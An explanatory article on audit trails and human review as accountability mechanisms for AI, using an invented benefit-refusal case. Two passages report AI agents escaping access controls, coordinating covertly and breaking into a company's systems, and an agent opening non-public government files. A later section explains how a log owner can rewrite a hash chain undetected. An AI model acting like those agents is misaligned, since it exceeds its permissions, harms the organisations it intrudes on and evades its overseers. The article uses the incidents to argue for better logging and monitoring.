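# Audit trails and human revision as accountability mechanisms in AI systems

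## What accountability requires

Audit trails and human revision are two ways to hold an organisation accountable for how it uses an AI system. An audit trail links the records a system writes automatically as it runs with records of human decisions, such as who approved or changed an output or who waived a rule. In human revision, a person examines the system's output and can accept, edit or reject it, or pass it to someone else. Both practices are older than computers, since a ledger is a kind of audit trail and a countersignature records that someone has reviewed a document.

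The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping but has become a term of general praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010), a Dutch scholar of public administration, cites a count of bills in the United States Congress between 2001 and 2006. In each two-year term, 50 to 70 bills had "accountability" in the title, and most hardly mentioned it again, let alone defined it. Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue that an official may display from a narrower sense, an arrangement between two parties. The arrangement is easier to check because people disagree about what the virtue consists of, while the arrangement exists only if somebody can call the official to account.

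### An actor, a forum and an account

Most writers on AI accountability borrow their definition from Bovens (2007), *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, meaning the person or body to which it owes this account. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may then face consequences. An actor can be an official or an agency, and a forum can be a superior, a journalist, a court or a parliament. The actor must be under an obligation, formal or informal, so a voluntary press release does not count. Consulting the public before a decision does not count either, because an account concerns conduct that has already happened.

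Scholars dispute the last element. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that sanctions must be possible, even if they are not used, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" because an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone but still secures redress. He also includes the power to block or amend a decision, which matters most to someone who has lost a benefit. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same model to AI and states more bluntly that there is no accountability without sanctions. He argues that understanding what an AI system did does not change the balance of power between the system and the people it affects. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for applications built on language models, lists the standards of judgement as a separate element. That seems a useful addition, because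 a forum with no agreed standard can ask questions but cannot decide anything.

The relation fails in a different way depending on which part is missing. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, read 43 real disputes through Bovens's model, and their cases illustrate most of the gaps:

- **No actor.** Job applicants alleged that screening tools from the software company Workday discriminated against them. Workday argued that it only supplied software and that the employers made the decisions. The court rejected the argument, but with the alleged harm spread over thousands of applicants and many employers, the case remained unresolved. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands.
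- **No explanation.** Idaho used a formula to set budgets under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, and claimed that the formula was a trade secret. The plaintiffs had to change their argument and complain that they had no meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts. They won a court-ordered replacement in 2017, which the state had still not fully put in place when Pi and colleagues wrote.
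- **No forum that can ask.** In Arkansas an algorithm allotted hours of home care, and nearly half of the recipients suffered substantial cuts. The state agency argued that they had to exhaust its administrative remedies before a court could look at the matter. The state's Supreme Court disagreed.
- **No consequences.** Several European data protection authorities fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. It has largely avoided paying, on the ground that it has no presence in Europe.

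Judgement can be missing too. Bovens doubts whether public reporting and citizens' panels amount to full accountability, because the people who read the reports often have no power to judge or sanction anyone. Pi and colleagues chose 43 well-documented disputes, most of which had drawn press or regulatory attention, so the cases show that these gaps occur but are little help in estimating how often.

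### Transparency, explainability and liability

Transparency means that information about a system or a process is open to view. It helps a forum, but it does not create one. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, gives the example of a computerised lottery. Anyone can understand the rules, and the code that picks a winner is short. Yet the operator can run the draw millions of times in private and announce the run that produced the preferred winner. The published code is correct, and nobody outside can show that anything went wrong. (Kroll adds that computer scientists know how to make such cheating detectable, which takes more than publication.)

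Explainability is narrower. It is the ability to tell a person, in terms they can follow, why a model produced a given output. A developer can do this without any duty to show the result to anyone. Even a good explanation of a model can miss the fault. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose people gave it or the assumptions they made when they used it. Kroll describes models built to predict deaths from pneumonia, which rated patients with asthma as low risk. Doctors knew these patients were at higher risk, but the hospital sent them all straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment improved their chances. An explanation confined to the model would show that asthma lowered the score, but not that the admission rule was the reason.

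Liability is a debt to someone who has suffered harm. Kroll uses the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 to distinguish it from accountability. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a number too large for its storage format crashed a subroutine, and the failure spread through the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's motion. The guidance software then received incorrect data and steered the rocket off course, and it self-destructed. Direct losses were about $370 million. The European Space Agency was clearly liable for the cost, but no individual or part of the development team had to answer directly for the failure, because programmers, designers, testers and managers had each looked only at their own part. The inquiry board did at least explain what happened, whereas in a confidential settlement the organisation pays and nobody has to give an explanation.

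Accountability can also exist without transparency, explainability or compensation. For example, a medical disciplinary board might question a doctor behind closed doors about a diagnosis she reached with software nobody can explain, and then suspend her. She would have answered for the diagnosis even though the public learned nothing, the software remained opaque and the patient received no money.

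### The benefit-office case

In an invented case, a woman who cleans offices part-time applies to a city's benefit office in early March for help with her rent. The office grants this help to single people whose income over the previous three months averaged no more than 1,400 euros a month. Her wages are 1,150 euros a month. Her bank statements also show a payment of 1,200 euros in February, when her previous landlord returned her deposit. Under the office's rules, a returned deposit is not income.

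A software company supplies the office's system. On 9 March the system processes her form and statements, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) drafts a decision. The draft counts the deposit as earnings, which adds 400 euros a month over three months and brings her monthly average to 1,550 euros. The draft is a refusal, and it contains a sentence accusing her of concealing income.

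A caseworker opens the draft on 10 March. She deletes the sentence about concealment, leaves the calculation unchanged, and signs the letter. It goes out that day and does not mention a model. In June the software company replaces the model with a newer version, and in August the caseworker moves to another department. In October the claimant appeals the refusal with the help of an advice centre. The appeal goes to an independent panel, which can uphold the decision, overturn it or send it back to the office.

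*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Here the software company is the provider and the benefit office is the deployer. An office that built a system and put it into service under its own name would be both. The benefit office's system would count as high-risk, because the European Commission's *Essential Services* lists as an example a system that analyses whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. If the software only summarised medical reports for a case handler who then had to review the relevant information in them, it would fall under an exception for narrow procedural tasks.

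Kun uses "agent" for the party that owes the account, but in engineering the word now usually means an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as files, browsers or other programs. *No One to Blame* (2026) contrasts such systems, which pursue open-ended goals over long periods with little human intervention, with passive tools that perform a strictly defined task. The benefit office's system is nearer to a tool. It would be an agent if it looked up the tax register, wrote to the landlord and posted the decision by itself. Either way, it is not the actor in Bovens's sense. Kroll holds that whoever answers must be capable of bearing responsibility, which leaves people and organisations; the machine is the subject of the records. Air Canada once claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which Pi and colleagues class as a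 way of denying responsibility.

Nevada's employment department chose a Google system to help decide appeals over unemployment benefits. The system was to use hearing transcripts and evidence to recommend approving, denying or modifying a claim, and at least one human referee was to review each recommendation. Officials expected the time for writing a decision to fall from several hours to five minutes in some cases, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. The rollout then took longer because the system was less accurate than the department wanted, as The Nevada Independent reported in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals*.

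### Why records and revision need each other

A forum uses records to review past decisions. In October, the panel can learn about the events of 9 and 10 March only from what people or systems recorded at the time and from the memory of a caseworker who has handled many claims since. Human revision happens earlier. The caseworker could have stopped the refusal before it reached the claimant, and a supervisor could have withdrawn it within days.

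Strictly speaking, revision alone is not accountability. Bovens distinguishes accountability from control, which includes orders, incentives and every other way of steering conduct in advance. A caseworker who corrects a draft is exercising control over the text, without receiving or giving any explanation. Her revision becomes part of an accountability relation only when someone can later ask her why she changed one sentence and left the calculation alone.

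Accountability requires a record of the human revision. Suppose the office keeps only the signed letter. The panel then cannot tell whether the caseworker wrote the refusal herself, rewrote a bad draft or approved it unread. Nor can it see that she deleted an accusation, which is fair evidence that she read at least part of the draft. Offices may lose this kind of information unintentionally, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". The people who design and use a system do not think to record the human and organisational steps, perhaps because they do not realise that anyone will need them. Their remedy is to make the whole process reviewable by recording it well enough for an outsider to judge.

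The dependence runs the other way too. Kroll warns that records do little for accountability if they are "ignored, unseen, or simply not acted upon". Suppose now that the office kept everything: the draft, the deletion, the times, the version of the model. If the model treated returned deposits as income in March, it probably did so in other claims that spring, and the stored drafts would contain the pattern. Nobody looked, so the refusals kept going out. A record has an effect only through a person who reads it and has the power to change something, whether that is one decision, the model or the office's instructions to its staff. (Whether the caseworker had the time, knowledge and authority to use that power is a further question.)

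### What the appeal panel will ask

Several forums could be interested in this refusal. An auditor might want to know how many refusals were wrong and what they cost, and a city councillor might ask why the office bought the system. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, in which each forum wants different information and applies its own criteria. The panel is considering one decision, so its questions are specific to that decision.

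1. What information did the office hold about the claimant on 10 March, and which parts of it did the system use?
2. Which rule on income was in force that day, and did the calculation follow it?
3. Which version of the model produced the draft, under what instructions, and can anyone still run it?
4. What exactly was in the draft before the caseworker opened it?
5. What did she change, and what reason did she give?
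6. Did she check the calculation or only the wording? Which documents did she open, and how long did she spend on them?
7. Could she have rejected the draft on her own authority?
8. Has anyone altered the records since March, and how would the panel know?
9. Did the same error affect other claimants, and when did the office or the provider learn of it?
10. Who answers for the error: the caseworker, her superiors, the office as a body, or the provider?

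## What an audit trail contains

Each entry in an audit trail records one event. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, or an expected change that does not happen. The panel can answer most of its questions about March only if the right events have entries and those entries have the right fields.

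### One entry, field by field

The system should write an entry when the model drafts the refusal on 9 March. The table shows that entry with invented values. Most of its fields come from a core schema that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes for every event. That schema puts the input, output and configuration in a general field for details.

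| Field | Entry of 9 March |
| --- | --- |
| Event number | 48213 |
| Time | 9 March, 14:02:07, Central European Time |
| System and actor | Claims system; drafting service, which starts when a form arrives |
| Event type | Draft decision generated |
| Model | Drafting model, version 3.2 |
| Dataset | Examples used to adapt the model, version 7 |
| Deployment | Rent help, city benefit office |
| Input | Claim form and bank statements, as they stood at 14:02 |
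| Output | Full text of the draft: refusal, average income 1,550 euros |
| Configuration | Instructions, version 12; income rules, version 4; generation settings |
| Link to previous entry | Fingerprint of entry 48212 |

The recorded time matters mainly because it shows the order of events. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, calls for timestamps as precise as the type of event requires and, where feasible, entries listed in the order the events occurred. Timestamps to the second are precise enough for a benefit office, but the clocks on two systems can differ. If the claims system's clock runs four minutes ahead of the mail system's, the trail could show the letter leaving before the caseworker signed it.

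The actor can be a person or a piece of software. In the 10 March entry, the actor is the caseworker, provided she has her own login. If the caseworkers share a login, the entry identifies only the office.

Identifiers have to be exact, because a label such as "current model" would have pointed to a different model after June. The input has the same problem if the entry only links to the claimant's file. If she uploads a letter from her previous landlord in April, the link would lead in October to a file containing a document the model never received, so the system has to store a copy of the file or its version number.

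The office may want to shorten the output it records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that entries about a model's requests and responses can hold redacted summaries and hashes, with a pointer to fuller logs under stricter access, to protect privacy and limit volume. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text. It can confirm that a draft someone produces in October is the draft from March, but nobody can recover the draft from it. If the office deletes the fuller log in the summer and keeps only the hash, the panel cannot find out what the caseworker saw.

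The configuration includes the instructions the model received, the version of the income rules, and the settings that control how much the model's answers vary. These details can change who is at fault for an error. If the instructions were to treat every incoming payment as income, whoever wrote them caused the error, and retraining the model would not fix it.

The last field ties each entry to the one before, so that a later change or deletion shows up when someone checks the sequence.

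The schema from Ojewale and colleagues has no field for a claim number. It organises the trail around the life of a model, so an auditor can use the identifiers to retrieve everything that happened to version 3.2, but the panel wants the full history of one woman's application. The schema allows extra required fields for particular sectors, and a benefit office should add the claim number first.

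### The entries in the benefit-office case

The case should leave at least five entries, all carrying the claim number except the fourth, which concerns every claim.

1. **9 March, draft generated.** This is the entry in the table.
2. **10 March, draft revised.** The actor is the caseworker. The details contain the sentence she deleted, a note that the rest of the text is unchanged, and her reason.
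3. **10 March, decision signed and sent.** The actor is again the caseworker. The details contain the final letter and the outcome.
4. **June, model replaced.** The actor is the software company. The details give the old and new versions, the reason for the change, the person at the office who approved it, and where the company keeps the old version.
5. **October, appeal opened.** The actor is the clerk who registers it. The details identify the contested letter and tell the office to stop deleting anything connected with it.

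From the first entry, the panel can learn what information the office had, which rules were in force, which version of the model was used and the text of the draft. The second shows what the caseworker changed. None of the five shows whether she checked the calculation.

Suppose the office's procedure tells caseworkers to confirm the income calculation before they sign, and the caseworker signs without confirming it. An ordinary log would have no entry for the missing confirmation, and in October nobody could tell whether she had skipped the step, the confirmation button had failed, or the system never logged confirmations. Under the CEN draft's definition, the absence of an expected change is an event, so the system can record that she signed without confirming the calculation.

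### How other records differ

Software already produces plenty of logs, mostly for the people who maintain it. A debugging log helps a programmer find out why something broke. On 9 March it would show that the request arrived, that the model answered within a few seconds and that no error occurred. It would not show that the refusal was wrong, because nothing had crashed. The international draft has the same weakness, at least as VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, describes it. Most of the information on VDE's list concerns software errors: error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. A system could log all of that without recording how it arrived at 1,550 euros.

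Developers also use experiment tracking tools, which store the settings, data, code version and scores of each training run. The software company could use these records to compare version 3.2 with version 3.1. Ojewale and colleagues object that these tools serve developers and often omit who approved a change, on what conditions and why.

A model card is a document, usually compiled by hand for a particular release, that describes a model's abilities, training data, tests and limitations. It might report how often the model calculated income correctly in tests, which would help a city decide whether to buy the system, but it cannot show how the model treated a particular claimant's deposit.

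*Accountability Capture*, by Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, distinguishes between records from a system, which describe what it did, and records about it, such as risk assessments and staff manuals. The panel needs both, because the log can show that the caseworker signed the letter but not whether the office expected her to check the income first, which is in the manual. Connecting them takes some work, since people often keep records about a system by hand. In the paper's survey of 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, 47% said their organisation still kept some records manually, often system documentation. The panel can use a manual only if someone can tell which edition applied in March.

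### From training to incident response

The five entries begin with the claimant's application, but other people had already chosen, adapted and approved the model. Ojewale and colleagues extend the trail back to its training. They describe what to record at each stage:

| Stage | Technical events | Human decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the base model | Sources and filtering of the data, training settings, test results | Whether to start training, and on what terms to release the model |
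| Choosing a base model | Name, version, licence and source | Who owns the project, and whether it can go ahead |
| Adapting and testing it | Versions of the data and instructions, training runs, test results | Whether the system is ready, for which use and on what conditions |
| Deployment | What went live, when and with which configuration | Who can use the system, change it or restore an earlier version |
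| Operation and incidents | Requests and responses, blocked outputs, changes in performance, incidents opened and resolved | Whether to patch the system, restore an earlier version or suspend it |

No single organisation is likely to hold all of this. The benefit office doesn't know how the base model's developer filtered its data, and the software company may not know that the caseworker deleted a sentence. Ojewale and colleagues therefore propose that each organisation keep its own trail and publish signed references to it and a few harmless details, such as version numbers. An auditor could then trace version 3.2 from the office's trail to the company's without the company having to show the city its training data.

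The framework's most useful feature is its separate entries for human decisions, which are of three types. An approval permits something, such as using a dataset or putting a version into service. A waiver permits a departure from the usual controls, limited in time or scope. An attestation is a statement that someone puts their name to, for example that the tests are complete. Each entry includes the person responsible, their reason or statement, the versions it covers, any restrictions, and references to documents such as a risk assessment.

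In the benefit-office case, a waiver could matter more than anything the model produced. Suppose that in January the head of the housing department signed a waiver allowing the system to be used until the end of June, although the company had not yet tested it on one-off payments. The draft of 9 March would then look less like an accident. Without a record of the waiver, the panel might never learn that anybody knew about the gap. An attestation is weaker evidence. If the company attests in January that it has tested the income calculation, the entry proves only that the company said so, and the panel would still need the test results to know whether it was true.

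The architecture has three layers:

- **Capture.** Small pieces of code, attached to software that developers already use, produce the technical entries. People enter approvals, waivers and attestations through a form or a command.
- **Store.** All the entries go into one sequence to which the system can only add.
- **Use.** An auditor can check whether the sequence is intact, filter it by model or deployment, compare two versions, and export part of it for a court or regulator. The export can itself leave an entry, which shows who looked at what.

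Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library to demonstrate the design. It records training runs and web requests, provides commands for the three kinds of human decision, writes one event per line to a file, and checks whether anyone has altered the file. They describe it as a representative subset of the architecture. The library shows that a programmer can attach this kind of logging to common tools with a few lines of code. They did not test it in an organisation. Their two scenarios, a bank's mortgage chatbot and an assistant that drafts medical notes, are hypothetical, and they give no measurements to support their claim that the effort is modest. They leave to future research how auditors would use such a trail and whether having one changes anyone's behaviour. Attaching the code is probably a smaller obstacle than getting people to log decisions they now make informally, such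 as waivers a head of department grants in conversation.

Even with better software, an audit trail cannot show that one event caused another. It can show that the company changed the instructions on 2 March and that the model miscounted a deposit a week later, but not that the change caused the error. To check, somebody has to run the old instructions again, or at least read them.

### What agents add

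Suppose the office gave the whole claim to an agent, which checked the tax register and emailed her previous landlord. If the audit trail had only one entry for the form and one for the letter, the panel would not be able to see what the agent did in between.

Each use of a tool needs its own entry, with the request, the result and a link to the task it served. The trail must also include what the agent read before it acted, because this material can change what it does next. If the landlord replied that the tenant still owed him money, and the agent refused the claim a minute later, the panel would want to see that email. A 2026 opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine calls for a record of where such material came from, when the agent retrieved it, and whether it influenced a decision. Influence is much harder to record than the other two, because a log can show that the email arrived before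 the refusal but not that it affected the decision.

The trail should also record the permissions in force when the agent acted. At launch the office might have let the agent read only the tax register, and someone might have added access to email later. For each consequential action, Infosecurity Magazine recommends recording the decision to allow it, the version of the policy behind that decision, and any human approval. Separate software should make and record the decision to allow the action, so that the evidence does not depend on the model's own reasoning about what it was allowed to do.

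The entry should also identify both the agent and the person who delegated the task to it, and the office should have a named owner for the agent, so that the forum knows whom to question. An agent may run under a shared account or someone else's login. If it used the caseworker's login, the tax register's log would show that she had looked up the claimant, when in fact the agent had.

When a system has several agents, the messages between them are also evidence. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating got past the controls on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that roughly 700 of them went on to join the attack. A separate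 list of tool calls for each agent would have shown the investigators what each one did, but little about how the agents had influenced one another.

Infosecurity Magazine bases its argument on incidents like this one and does not report any trial of the logging it recommends. It recommends less detailed logging for an agent that summarises public documents than for one that can move money or change records. An agent that decides rent claims belongs in the second group.

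### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically while they operate. According to VDE, the logs serve three purposes: detecting risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list, and not for other high-risk systems, such as those that assess benefit claims. Logs for remote biometric identification must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

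The duty in Article 12 does not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act itself, including decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 12 would therefore not apply to a benefits refusal sent in March 2027.

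Two standards should eventually fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, describes how to log events in AI systems in general. EN 18229-1, the European draft that contains the definition of an event, builds on it and links it to the Act. If the European Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

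Neither standard was final in June, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) described their progress. The international standard had just reached the final draft stage, and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists its European version as a final draft as well. EN 18229-1 went out to the national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. This would leave providers about six months before the first deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut that lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive result at the comment stage. If the logging standard takes this route, providers will get it sooner, but any faults raised in the comments will have to wait for the next version to be corrected.

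Under the European draft, the level of logging varies by system. The provider decides how much traceability suits the system's intended purpose, then examines the hazardous situations it has identified, meaning circumstances in which people are exposed to harm. Worse hazards bring additional requirements. The provider first considers whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must ensure that the logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace its source. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, and the draft explicitly includes economic interference.

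The harm from a wrong refusal of rent help is hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. The office can pay the missed months after a successful appeal, but back payment does not return the claimant's flat if she has lost it in the meantime. The provider has to classify the harm in advance, and it knows less than the office about how close the claimants are to eviction.

Nobody can record everything, so it makes sense to tie the logs to known hazards, and the international draft also uses risk to decide which events to log. But a provider can only plan for hazards it has thought of. If the software company had anticipated returned deposits, it would presumably have corrected the calculation. Otherwise, it would have had no reason to log how the model classified them. The ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running,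 and the CEN draft requires continued reassessment of which events to record. But a reassessment in May would improve the logs only from then on and would not add missing information to the record of a refusal in March.

The draft's idea of traceability is also narrower than the panel's. Under Article 12, it means that an authority or the provider can reconstruct enough from the automatic logs to verify that the system operated in line with the version on the market and within its intended purpose. It doesn't mention the claimant or the appeal panel. A system that counts deposits as income could pass this test if it is the approved version and drafts refusals as intended. The logs might also lack the caseworker's reasons, although the international draft does list human interventions among the events that can trigger an entry. An office that wants to defend its decisions should treat Article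 12 as a minimum and ask the provider for more in the contract.

### Does more logging mean more accountability?

Recording more helps when the alternative is a missing record, but the benefit falls off quickly. If the office handles 3,000 claims a month and each leaves 40 entries, seven months of claims will have produced 840,000 entries by October. The panel's questions about the claimant herself are still manageable, because a search for her claim number returns 40 entries. Its ninth question, whether the same error affected other people, is much harder. If each entry stores the draft only as text, somebody has to read the other drafts. The three months before the company replaced the model account for about 9,000 of them, which would take 750 hours to read at five minutes each. Searching for the word "deposit" would be quicker, but it would miss the statements where a bank had labelled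 the payment as a transfer.

One more field, recording each payment the system counted as income and its category, would save the auditor most of this work by making it possible to list the returned deposits in minutes. Thousands of extra entries about memory use and response times would not help. Ojewale and colleagues concede that long-running systems can generate millions of records and that accountability then requires tools to summarise them and pick out anomalies, but their own library offers only simple filters.

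Still, the case for keeping a lot is stronger than this example suggests, because in March nobody knew that the category of a payment would matter. The full draft and the original bank statements are hard to search, but an auditor can extract the missing field from them later, which would be impossible if the office had recorded only the fields it considered important. For decisions about individuals, it seems wise to keep the complete input and output and to be much more selective about technical measurements. Somebody then has to protect the stored bank statements and other private papers. Ojewale and colleagues prefer metadata to raw text, which protects privacy better but is less useful to the panel.

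Kroll's warning about unread records applies no matter how many records a system keeps. Infosecurity Magazine describes an evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute in which monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff contained the incident within an hour. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Nobody notified the agency, Services Australia, until 10 September. These incidents don't show how much logging either system had, but they suggest that the time between an event and a reaction depends heavily on whether anyone is watching for it.

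Most organisations appear content with what they record. In Chappidi and colleagues' survey, 87% of participants said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically, and only 15% thought it was failing to record something it should. The participants were recruited through an online platform, most had no more than five years' experience, and they were describing their own employers. Only 11% reported that anyone outside the organisation had ever queried or challenged its records, so much of this satisfaction has not been tested by outside scrutiny. Problems with the records had been found by 16% of participants, including missing details, irrelevant or excessive information, and inconsistencies that nobody could reconcile.

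More recording can also make the records worse, because people adapt when their work is recorded. Of the 100 participants, 23 said that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. Some employees were reluctant or had trouble with the technology, but one participant described colleagues who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit.

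## When a log can be trusted as evidence

Before the panel relies on the office's log, it needs to know that the entries were true when the system wrote them, that none is missing, that nobody has changed any since, and that each comes from the person or program it names. The panel's eighth question, whether anyone has altered the records since March, addresses only the third of these conditions. A log can meet any one of them without meeting the others. For example, a log that nobody has altered may have been full of errors from the start.

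| Property | How it could fail in the benefit office | What supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True when written | The system records that the caseworker opened the bank statements, when she only opened the page that lists them | Tests of the software; comparison with records from elsewhere, such as the bank |
| None missing | The logging service stops for an hour on 10 March, or someone deletes an entry in June | Consecutive event numbers; counts from a second system; for deletions, a hash chain or Merkle tree with a value held outside the office |
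| None changed | Someone rewrites the caseworker's reason after the appeal arrives | A hash chain or Merkle tree with a value held outside the office |
| Attributable | An administrator makes an entry under the caseworker's login | Personal logins; digital signatures |

Cryptography helps most against later changes to log entries and forged authorship. It can reveal a deletion, but not an event that the system never recorded, and it does almost nothing to establish that an entry is true.

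### How a hash chain reveals a change

In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry itself and on the previous fingerprint. Suppose a toy chain has three entries, the numbers 12, 45 and 30, and starts from an agreed value of 7. For each entry, the program multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the entry, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. In symbols, h(i) = (31 × h(i−1) + x(i)) mod 101, where x(i) is the entry and h(i) is its fingerprint.

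| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 31 × 7 + 12 = 229 | 27 |
| 45 | 31 × 27 + 45 = 882 | 74 |
| 30 | 31 × 74 + 30 = 2,324 | 1 |

Suppose someone changes 45 to 46. The second fingerprint should then be 75 and the last 32, but the log still contains 74 and 1, so anyone who repeats the calculation will find the mismatch. If someone deleted the middle entry instead, the last fingerprint should be 59, not 1.

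The toy function is easy to cheat because it has only 101 possible results. Someone who changes 45 to 46 can hide it by also changing 30 to 100, which makes the chain end in 1 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which turns a text of practically any length into a number of 256 binary digits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. The Python library from Ojewale and colleagues uses SHA-256. To check a log, it recalculates every fingerprint from a fixed starting value and reports where the first mismatch occurs.

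The owner of the log can recalculate the whole chain even if it uses SHA-256, because the function is public and involves no secret. In the toy log, the owner changes 45 to 46, replaces 74 with 75 and 1 with 32, and every fingerprint is then correct. A computer could do the same to hundreds of thousands of entries in seconds. The altered log would pass the library's check, which compares the log only with itself. So would a log missing its last few entries, since the first two rows of the table are a valid chain on their own.

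The remedy is to give an outsider a fingerprint before anyone has a reason to cheat. If the office had sent the panel's clerk the value 1 in March, the clerk could have detected the change in October, when the log's third entry ended with 32 instead. An outsider who held only the first value, 27, could verify the entry 12 but not the other two. An office that sends out its latest fingerprint every midnight can still rewrite that day's entries undetected until midnight, but not the previous day's.

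### Timestamps and signatures

The outsider can be a timestamping service. The office sends it a fingerprint of the entries, which is only a number, so the service never sees the claimant's papers. The service adds the time, signs the result and sends it back. This proves that the entries existed by then, but not that the events took place at the times recorded, because an office could invent a week of entries on Friday and have them timestamped that evening.

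Ojewale and colleagues recommend outside timestamps for logs that an organisation keeps in ordinary files. They also mention storage that allows each record to be written only once, and a shared ledger that a neutral party runs for several organisations. Write-once storage is convenient, but the panel then has to trust that the device worked and that nobody replaced it.

A digital signature helps establish who wrote an entry. The signer uses a private key to sign, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the caseworker signs her entry of 10 March with a key that only she holds, the office cannot later substitute a better reason for the one she gave, and she will find it hard to deny that she gave it. But the signature identifies only the key, so linking it to a person depends on who could use that key. Many offices would probably find it easier to let the claims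 system store everyone's keys and sign on their behalf, but an administrator might then be able to sign as the caseworker. Signing each entry also does not prevent someone from deleting an entry along with its signature, so the office needs the chain as well.

### Merkle trees

A chain is slow to check. To compare the entry of 10 March with a fingerprint the office lodged months later, the panel has to work through every entry in between, most of which concern other people. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. With eight entries, the program calculates a fingerprint for each, then combines the fingerprints of entries 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. It combines the four results into two, one for entries 1–4 and one for 5–8, and then combines those into a single value, the root. Changing any entry changes the root, so the office only has to lodge the root with an outsider.

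An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry belongs to the tree with a given root. Suppose the caseworker's revision is entry 3. The office gives the panel that entry and three fingerprints, one each for entry 4, entries 1–2 and entries 5–8. The panel calculates the fingerprint of entry 3 and combines it with the one for entry 4. It combines the result with the one for entries 1–2, and then with the one for entries 5–8. If the final result matches the lodged root, the entry was in the log, in exactly this form, when the office lodged that root. For the 840,000 entries that the office accumulates in seven months, the panel would need only about 20 fingerprints and would see no other claimant's papers.

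A consistency proof shows that the office has only added to the log. Suppose an auditor holds a root from when the log had six entries and another from when it had eight. The office supplies the fingerprints for entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The auditor combines the first two, which should give the old root. She then combines the last two, and combines the fingerprint for 1–4 with the result, which should give the new root. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both versions.

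Crosby and Wallach (2009) take this approach in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They assume that the organisation keeping the log may be dishonest, and they rely on auditors to challenge it. The organisation has to prove to the auditors that individual events are still in the log and that the log agrees with what they saw before. Crosby and Wallach say earlier cryptographic methods were too slow, and report that their own design handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second in tests. At that rate, a month of entries from the benefit office would take little more than a minute, so computing time is not a good reason to leave a log unprotected. The protection covers events that the organisation logged while it was still honest. If it was dishonest from the first day, the proofs only show that its log has stayed consistent.

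The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the digital certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014), a post to a cryptography mailing list, points out that the system uses Merkle trees of this kind. Because the logs are public, a website's owner can look for certificates that somebody else obtained in the site's name. A benefit office cannot publish its log, so far fewer people will check it. The office could keep two trees, show one to the panel and the other to its auditor, and pass every test with both. The panel and the auditor would discover this only by comparing the two roots.

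### The Horizon case

One of the most damaging cases of misplaced trust in computer records happened at the British Post Office. Subpostmasters run most of its local branches as independent businesses. Around 2000 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supported by the technology company Fujitsu, in all its branches. It moved to an online version in 2010. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If a subpostmaster counted less than that, the accounts showed a shortfall.

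The Post Office took the shortfall as evidence that money was missing and that the subpostmaster was to blame. That conclusion required nearly every property in the table. The transactions had to be true and complete, and they had to come from the branch. If a customer pays in £500 and a bug records the payment twice, the accounts will show £1,000 going into the till, and the subpostmaster will appear to have lost or stolen £500 that never existed.

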